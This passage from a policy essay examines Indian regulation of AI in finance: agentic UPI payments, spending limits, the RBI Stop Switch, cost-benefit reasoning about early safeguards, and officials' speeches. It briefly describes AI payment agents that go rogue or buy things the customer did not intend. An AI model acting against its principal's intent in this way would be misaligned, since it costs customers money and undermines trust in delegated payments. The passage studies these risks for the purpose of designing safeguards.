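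A key with limits still cannot ensure that an agent buys what the customer meant. *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026), a newspaper column, describes an agent that orders a cheaper product than the one the customer normally buys. The purchase is within budget and will please a customer who cares most about price, but another customer would have refused it if asked.

Swaminathan favored advancing the safeguards along with the agents' abilities rather than keeping agents out of Indian banking. He also said that institutions "cannot delegate responsibility for the consequences" when they delegate tasks to technology.

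### Agents that pay in India

Indian companies had already begun to let agents make payments. In June 2026 the payment company Pine Labs launched P3P, a set of rules that lets an agent complete a UPI payment without a person confirming it. ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) reports that the customer gives permission once, in advance, through UPI's existing mandates. The first company to use P3P was Gullak, which sells digital gold and whose customers can tell an agent to buy when the price reaches a target. This is a fairly safe first use because the seller, product and price are fixed beforehand, but Pine Labs also advertises P3P for agents that browse, choose and negotiate.

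NPCI's larger plan for UPI was a framework that would let agents make small payments without approval each time, Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). Groceries and other frequent, low-value purchases were likely to come first. NPCI's Unified Agentic Protocol would build on two existing tools, according to Apetrei's *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (2026). UPI Circle lets an account holder allow another person or an agent to pay from the account. Reserve Pay lets a customer set money aside for several later payments. Banks were limiting these reserves to about $105 for up to 90 days, though NPCI might change both limits for agents.

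NPCI had planned to launch the protocol at a fintech conference in Mumbai on 10 September but told the industry late the evening before that it would wait. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites five unnamed people who said that NPCI was awaiting clearance from the RBI, which could take a few more months. The open questions included how to protect users and who is liable when an agent goes rogue. The protocol is supposed to register and verify agents, so that a bank can tell which agent is paying, for whom and within what limits. Swaminathan asked almost the same questions three months later, and there is no sign that NPCI had launched the protocol by then.

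The delay looks sensible given the size of UPI. According to the NPCI figures that Seth cites, UPI processed 24.51 billion payments in August 2026, or about 790 million a day. If agents made 1% of them and banks flagged 1% of those, people would have 79,000 payments a day to check. At ten minutes each, this would take more than 1,600 full-time reviewers, so the protocol has to rely mainly on limits that software enforces.

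The payment company Cashfree is testing such limits in a small trial. On 24 November it introduced a prepaid wallet, open only to invited customers, from which an AI assistant can pay electricity, broadband, gas and mobile phone bills. Makhana Mornings' *Cashfree's AI bill payments* (2026) explains that the customer sets the amount, the number of payments and an expiry date for each task. The assistant never sees the customer's card or bank details, and the customer can lose no more than the balance in the wallet. The customer also gets an alert for each transaction and can withdraw the permission.

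These limits stop some mistakes but not others. Makhana Mornings gives the example of a customer who allows one electricity payment of up to ₹2,000 by Friday. A bill of ₹1,850 for the wrong meter would pass all three checks.

| What the assistant does | Do the limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| Pays ₹18,500 instead of ₹1,850 | Yes, the amount is too high |
| Pays the same bill three times | Yes, after the first payment |
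| Pays the following week | Yes, the permission has expired |
| Pays the bill for the wrong meter | No |
| Pays a bill that the customer has already paid | No |

To prevent the last two mistakes, the wallet would need to check that the account number matched one the customer had confirmed, and check with the electricity company that the bill was still unpaid. Software can do both in less than a second. A person who received an alert for ₹1,850, roughly the usual amount, would probably not notice anything wrong.

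In a November 2026 draft, the RBI also proposed letting customers set limits on transactions and use a "Stop Switch" to block all outgoing payments, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) calls this a kill switch, but it is separate from the one in the model risk guidance, which lets a lender's staff turn off a model. The RBI designed the Stop Switch for fraud, particularly cases where criminals trick people into sending money. If it does block every outgoing payment, it should also stop payments by a malfunctioning AI agent.

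Another proposal in the same set would delay the recipient's access to the money, which could help human oversight more than either switch. An hour's delay on large or unusual payments would give a customer time to see an alert and a bank employee time to look at the case. Small payments could still go through without a delay, with low limits as their main protection.

None of these measures settles who pays when an agent stays within its limits but still makes a mistake. Swaminathan's principle is clear enough when a bank runs the agent, but less clear when the customer chose an assistant from a foreign developer and the bank carried out a valid instruction. The bank will argue that it did what the customer's agent told it to do, the developer will cite its terms of use, and the customer may bear the loss.

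## Should safeguards come before the harm?

Nageswaran's case for acting early has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People generally pay attention to a risk only after it has become a reality.
2. In finance, harm from AI would spread too fast for a late response to work.
3. Finance should therefore have safeguards in place before the harm occurs.

IANS's report quotes him stating both premises, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow from them. Harm may come quickly, when no one is prepared, and a particular safeguard could still be useless or cost more than the harm it prevents. The argument also assumes that someone already knows of a safeguard that would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. Most of the serious objections are to this unstated assumption.

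### What the premises need

The claim that people ignore risks is more plausible for firms than for officials. Rediff's *FATF Urges Fintech To Invest Against Emerging Tech Threats* (2026) reports a warning to the fintech industry in September from Vivek Aggarwal, vice-president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. He said the industry did not fully realise the risk from AI and other technologies and was investing too little against it. The RBI's 2025 survey also suggests that firms ignore risks, since only about one AI user in seven monitored its systems in real time.

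Indian officials, however, had been paying attention for some time. The RBI's committee reported a year before the speech, and the finance minister met the banks about Mythos in April. According to Business Today, Deputy Governor Swaminathan warned that month that AI without adequate safeguards could amplify existing weaknesses and create new kinds of harm. People can also overrate a risk that has just been in the news, and AI agents had been in the news for two weeks when Nageswaran spoke.

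The claim about speed is true of some financial harms. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American broker Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. Neither case involved modern AI, but an AI agent with access to the same systems could do damage just as fast. Malhotra made a similar point about payments, saying that fraud now moves "at the speed of an API call".

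A biased credit model causes harm much more slowly. If it wrongly rejects 50 people a week, a lender that discovers the fault after three months will have turned away about 650 good borrowers, but it can correct the model and invite them to apply again.

Even for fast harms, the speed argument supports preparing a response at least as much as it supports prevention. A spending limit, a rehearsed fallback and a way to cut off an agent's access all work even if nobody predicted what would go wrong. Knight's staff could not quickly work out which part of their software was at fault, but a limit that halted all the firm's trading after a $10 million loss would not have depended on their finding it.

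### The case against acting early

Regulators know least about a technology when it is new. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is young but cannot foresee its effects, and that by the time the effects are clear, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. Someone writing rules for AI in Indian banks in early 2025 would have thought mainly about chatbots and credit scores. Eighteen months later, the most urgent questions were about agents and software flaws. Under detailed rules from 2025, compliance staff would have spent much of their time on the wrong problems, and firms would have bought systems to meet those rules.

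Safeguards also tend to have fixed costs, such as an independent validator's salary, which large firms can bear more easily. A costly rule could therefore weaken competition in lending to small businesses and the self-employed, where Nageswaran thinks fintech firms make the most difference.

Europe's data protection law gives some evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the law took effect in 2018. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so the vendor market became about 17% more concentrated. Bank software is a different market, but a bank that has to examine every AI vendor has the same reason to use fewer of them and choose well-known ones.

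Requiring safeguards first also makes people wait for AI's benefits. In the earlier invented example, cash-flow data let a lender approve 135 more good borrowers out of every 1,000 applicants in the group its model had misjudged. If 10,000 such people apply each month, a six-month delay leaves 8,100 of them without a loan they would have repaid. In his August speech, Malhotra put the unmet demand for credit among small businesses at tens of trillions of rupees. He also argued that a fraud system based on fixed rules always lags behind criminals who change their methods, while a model that learns from transactions can catch an odd payment before the money is lost. A bank that postpones such a model for safety reasons leaves its customers more exposed to fraud in the meantime.

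Almost nobody sees these losses. A bank failure makes headlines and people blame the regulator, but a shopkeeper who never got a loan doesn't know that a better model would have approved her. Nageswaran worries that institutions neglect risks they have not yet experienced, but they also neglect benefits for the same reason, and a cautious regulator may be the last to notice those benefits.

### Scaling, trials and review dates

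The usual reply to these objections is that the rules should scale with the risk, as the RBI's risk tiers do. This reduces the total cost, though a small lender with one important model still bears most of the cost it would face under uniform rules.

The RBI has scaled a safeguard in this way before. In 2009 it began to require a second proof of identity, such as a password, for online card payments, when Indians made few of them. It exempted contactless card payments of up to ₹2,000 in 2015 and raised the limit to ₹5,000 in 2021. The RBI did not need to predict how criminals would steal card numbers to write the original rule, and it relaxed the rule where the possible loss was small and the extra step was a nuisance.

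Trials let a regulator learn before the stakes are high. The RBI runs a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products on real customers under supervision. In *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance*, his speech to the Global Fintech Fest on 10 September, Malhotra (2026) said that the sandbox now accepts applications at any time and urged firms to use it to help shape workable rules. If 5,000 customers in a trial each let an AI agent spend at most ₹2,000, they can lose no more than ₹10 million in total.

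But a trial that small cannot rule out rare faults. If the agents make 50,000 payments without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 17,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If agents later made 1% of India's UPI payments, that rate would produce about 470 serious errors a day. A trial at one firm also cannot show what happens when 20 firms run the same agent.

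A review date helps regulators correct rules that turn out to be wrong. The RBI set up a unit in October 2025 to review each of its regulations every five to seven years. That interval is sensible for most banking rules but far too long for AI. In May 2026 the council of financial regulators' sub-committee, which Malhotra chairs, discussed progress on assessing the impact of regulation, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *33rd Meeting of the FSDC Sub-Committee* (2026). An annual review would be more useful for AI rules. It would need someone with a reason to argue for repeal, because large firms that have already paid to comply may prefer to keep a rule that their smaller competitors find hard to afford.

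Indian courts have also limited how regulators can act before harm occurs. In April 2018 the RBI told banks and other regulated firms to stop serving cryptocurrency businesses. The Supreme Court struck the order down in March 2020. It accepted that the RBI may act before harm occurs, but found the order disproportionate, partly because the RBI could not point to any damage to the firms it regulates. A cap on what an AI agent may spend would probably pass this test, but a general ban on AI in lending might well fail it.

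### What a safeguard is worth

The value of acting early depends on the numbers, and an invented example shows how. Indian officials count large sums in crore, and one crore is ten million. Suppose a bank faces a 2% chance each year of an AI failure that would cost ₹10,000 crore. Its expected loss is 2% of ₹10,000 crore, or ₹200 crore a year. A safeguard would halve the chance to 1%, so it is worth

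(0.02 − 0.01) × ₹10,000 crore = ₹100 crore a year.

The bank should buy the safeguard if it costs ₹60 crore a year, but at ₹150 crore it should look for something cheaper instead.

The cost of a safeguard includes any benefit it delays. If the ₹60 crore version also delays a fraud model that would have saved customers ₹50 crore a year, its full cost is ₹110 crore and it no longer pays. This creates a problem for Nageswaran's argument, because he has also said that a proper cost-benefit analysis of AI must wait for the market bubble to deflate. A bank can estimate its losses and the price of a safeguard without knowing what AI is worth to the economy, but if the safeguard delays AI for its customers, the bank also needs to know what AI is worth to them.

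#### When nobody knows the probability

Nobody has a record of AI disasters at Indian banks from which to calculate the 2%. The bank can instead work out how likely the disaster would have to be for each safeguard to pay:

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Value of halving it | Safeguard costing ₹60 crore | Safeguard costing ₹150 crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | ₹25 crore | Loses ₹35 crore | Loses ₹125 crore |
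| 1.2% | ₹60 crore | Breaks even | Loses ₹90 crore |
| 2% | ₹100 crore | Gains ₹40 crore | Loses ₹50 crore |
| 3% | ₹150 crore | Gains ₹90 crore | Breaks even |
| 5% | ₹250 crore | Gains ₹190 crore | Gains ₹100 crore |

The directors then only need to agree on whether the chance is above 1.2% for the cheap safeguard, or above 3% for the expensive one, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

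The directors would learn very little about rare disasters by waiting. Suppose they think the true annual chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The probability of getting through five years without a disaster is 95% if the annual chance is 1%, and 86% if it is 3%. After five quiet years, they should therefore lower the probability they give the 3% figure only from 50% to about 47%. They would learn much more, without waiting for a disaster, from near misses, tests in which people deliberately attack the system, and other banks' failures.

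If such evidence does arrive, a review date becomes valuable. If the chance is 1%, halving the risk is worth ₹50 crore and the bank should drop the ₹60 crore safeguard, but at 3% it is worth ₹150 crore and the bank should keep it. Buying the safeguard now and reconsidering it next year is better than refusing it or committing to it for ten years, provided the bank can cancel it cheaply.

When the probability is unknown and the imagined loss is large enough, a consultant can use this reasoning to justify any safeguard at any price. The bank should at least ask for a plausible account of how the AI system could cause the loss. The October thefts from two Mumbai lenders make one such account easy to give. Explaining how a chatbot could bring down the payment system would take many more steps.

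#### When the loss cannot be undone

The calculation treats one loss of ₹10,000 crore as equivalent to ten losses of ₹1,000 crore, but the two are very different for most banks. A bank with ₹8,000 crore of capital could absorb the smaller losses over several years and rebuild its capital from profits, while the single large loss would make it insolvent.

The bank's failure would also hurt people who had no say in the decision. Suppose frozen payments, lost credit and panic at other banks would cost everyone else another ₹15,000 crore. The total loss would then be ₹25,000 crore, and cutting the yearly chance of failure by one percentage point would be worth ₹250 crore. On these figures, the safeguard's benefit to the country exceeds its ₹150 crore cost.

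The bank's owners would still refuse it. They can lose at most their ₹8,000 crore, so the same reduction in risk is worth only ₹80 crore a year to them. They would buy the ₹60 crore safeguard voluntarily, but the better one only if a regulator required it. I think this gap is a stronger reason for early rules than the one Nageswaran gave, because it would exist even if every banker paid close attention to risk.

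Irreversible harm can also be an argument against a safeguard, since some safeguards may lead lenders to refuse credit. A family refused credit during a bad season may sell its land or close its shop, and a loan approved two years later will not bring either back. Each of these losses is small compared with a bank failure, but there may be many thousands of them.

### Malhotra and Sitharaman

Malhotra addressed bankers in Mumbai four days after Nageswaran's remarks and began instead with the case for using AI. He said the RBI sees AI as a capability to harness responsibly and "not merely as a risk to be contained". He gave five reasons why banks "cannot afford to sit on the sidelines": cheaper and wider credit, better service, inclusion through voice services in Indian languages, lower running costs, and protection against AI-enabled fraud. He urged every bank to ask how it could adopt AI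 faster.

The second half of the speech was about risks, and most of it was in line with Nageswaran's views. Malhotra told banks to treat an inventory of AI systems, board-approved policies and testing before deployment as immediate priorities. A bank remains responsible for its decisions, and he said it could not answer a customer, an auditor or the RBI with "the model decided". He also warned that careless use of AI could create exclusion and instability faster than banks and regulators could keep up, which is close to Nageswaran's point about time.

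Malhotra differs most clearly from Nageswaran in his September speech. The RBI, he said, regulates lightly while an innovation is new and its risks are contained, and steps in when the activity is large enough to threaten the system or when firms treat consumers badly. This is the standard answer to Collingridge's problem, and it works if a regulator can watch an activity grow. But software can go from a trial to millions of users within weeks, and Nageswaran's warning is about that situation. In the same speech, Malhotra cautioned firms against growing first and asking for forgiveness later, and said that a large fintech firm becomes "too significant to be careless". He also said the RBI was working on a broader AI governance framework for finance, to anticipate change as well as respond to it.

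In practice the RBI has sometimes been more cautious than its stated philosophy. That same week, the plan to let AI agents pay through UPI was awaiting RBI clearance, before any customer had used the new protocol. By 3 October Malhotra was listing AI-driven cyber risk among five threats to financial stability, along with global debt, asset prices, leverage and private credit, according to Hindustan Times' *Global debt, AI risks among 5 financial stability threats* (2026).

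Sitharaman spoke at the Global Fintech Fest on 11 September, the day after Malhotra, and her speech was closer to Nageswaran's. Business Standard's *FM calls for AI safeguards to keep pace with rapid technology evolution* (2026) reports that she wanted safeguards to come quickly and keep changing with the technology. Otherwise, she said, society would be left to deal with rogue AI, which she called "an unsustainable distribution of risk". The phrase fits the invented bank, whose owners would keep the savings from a weak safeguard while others bore most of the loss. She was also responding to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared that self-improving AI could kill people, and she asked who in the industry would reassure the public.

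The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026) quotes her as saying that "responsibility must remain human and institutional". She said that riskier uses need more scrutiny before and after deployment, and that the need for review, explanation and appeal grows with the seriousness of a decision's consequences. Her position on appeals goes further than the RBI's June draft, which gives rejected applicants no right to appeal.

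She did not ask banks to hold back from AI. She said institutions that rely entirely on old systems could become less capable and eventually disappear. Both newspapers report that she then described the real choice as one between "responsible" and "well-managed" adoption, though she presumably meant that adoption should be both. A year earlier, in September 2025, she had called for a soft touch and opposed regulation that wipes out the technology itself, according to Chitravanshi and Saha's *In AI world, regulation must keep pace with tech*. In 2026 she still wanted to avoid stifling innovation, but spent much more of her time on safety.

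She and Malhotra also differ slightly on firms at the edge of regulation. He said that many fintech firms are rightly outside the RBI's full rules, which should not burden young companies. She said that a financial activity should not escape appropriate oversight merely because a technology platform provides it or because it falls between two sectors, according to Prokerala's *FM Sitharaman urges RBI to 'sharpen capability' of digital Rupee platform* (2026). The word "appropriate" is compatible with both views, and Malhotra also wants the same activity to be treated the same way whoever performs it.

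The three therefore differ mostly in emphasis. All of them want banks to use AI and people to remain responsible for it, and Malhotra and Sitharaman both explicitly asked for checks before deployment. Their jobs partly explain the difference in tone. The RBI has to answer for expensive credit and slow service as well as for failures, while an adviser can issue a warning and leave others to work out the downsides of following it. They might disagree over a particular product that was useful, popular and not yet well understood, but none of them named a product that should wait.

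### The October council meeting

The Financial Stability and Development Council, which Sitharaman chairs, met on 23 October with both Malhotra and Nageswaran present. In its statement, the council called for vigilance over geopolitical uncertainty, the "AI boom" and a steep rise in global bond yields, Business Standard reports. It also recognised a need for adequate safeguards and "proactive efforts" against risks to financial stability.

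The council's call to be proactive is weak evidence that it endorsed the adviser's argument, because the council had used almost the same sentence in June 2025, as Indian PSU's *Union Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Chairs 29th Meeting* shows. The list of threats was new. It includes "AI boom" alongside bond yields, so the phrase most likely refers to high share prices and heavy investment rather than to agents or credit models. That is closer to Nageswaran's remark about a bubble than to his warning about security. The council dealt with security separately, when it took note of the cybersecurity strategy.

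Sitharaman also asked the council to meet more often and on a fixed schedule. That may matter more than the wording of the statement, because the two meetings were 16 months apart and AI changed a lot in between.

### What the adviser said earlier

The Economic Surveys prepared under Nageswaran had mostly discussed AI in terms of jobs and money. The July 2024 Survey said that AI made prospects uncertain for workers at every skill level. The next Survey, in January 2025, included a chapter on AI and labour, and argued that India had time to strengthen its institutions because the technology was still at an early stage.

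The latest Survey, published in January 2026, has a chapter on how India should develop AI. It favours small models built for particular tasks over an expensive race to build the largest ones, and argues that arriving late has some advantage because India can learn from other countries' mistakes. On regulation, it recommends improving coordination first, then building capacity, and leaving binding measures until last. Elsewhere, the Survey puts the chance of a severe global crisis in 2026 at 10% to 20%, with consequences possibly worse than those of the 2008 crisis, and names heavily debt-financed investment in AI infrastructure as one possible source.

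His doubts about the AI bubble in August were therefore not new, but his urgency was. In 19 months he had gone from arguing in a Survey that India had time to arguing in a speech that finance did not. The earlier statement concerned jobs, which change over years, while the August warning was "particularly" about finance, where a stolen payment is gone in minutes. But the events of 2026 probably changed his mind as well. The latest Survey came out before Anthropic announced Mythos and before any of the developers disclosed a break-in.

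The preference for leaving binding measures until last is harder to reconcile with the adviser's speech. The two are compatible if he meant that firms should protect themselves now and that rules should follow when regulators know more. He asked for a focus on safety and did not propose a law, which fits that reading. But this plan relies on firms to act before they are required to, and his first premise is that they generally don't.

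A week before the speech, the finance ministry gave a similar but broader message. It said India should become more resilient because of AI and the use of supply chains as weapons, and called for faster policy responses, mainly to attract investment, according to webindia123's *Finance Ministry flags AI, supply-chain risks, calls for faster policy implementation* (2026).

### The industry's response

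No bank, fintech firm or industry body appears to have replied publicly to Nageswaran. The closest to an industry view came a month later at the Global Fintech Fest, where Setty, of State Bank of India, called accuracy, accountability and fair access essential for AI in banking, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Treat Data As Fiduciary Responsibility RBI Gov Tells Fintechs* (2026). The list covers two of Nageswaran's concerns, exclusion and human responsibility, though Setty was not responding to him.

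Firms had little reason to respond. Nageswaran had asked for nothing specific that they could accept or refuse, and few executives would want to argue in public against safety. But the industry did comment at length on the RBI's June draft, which would cost it money.
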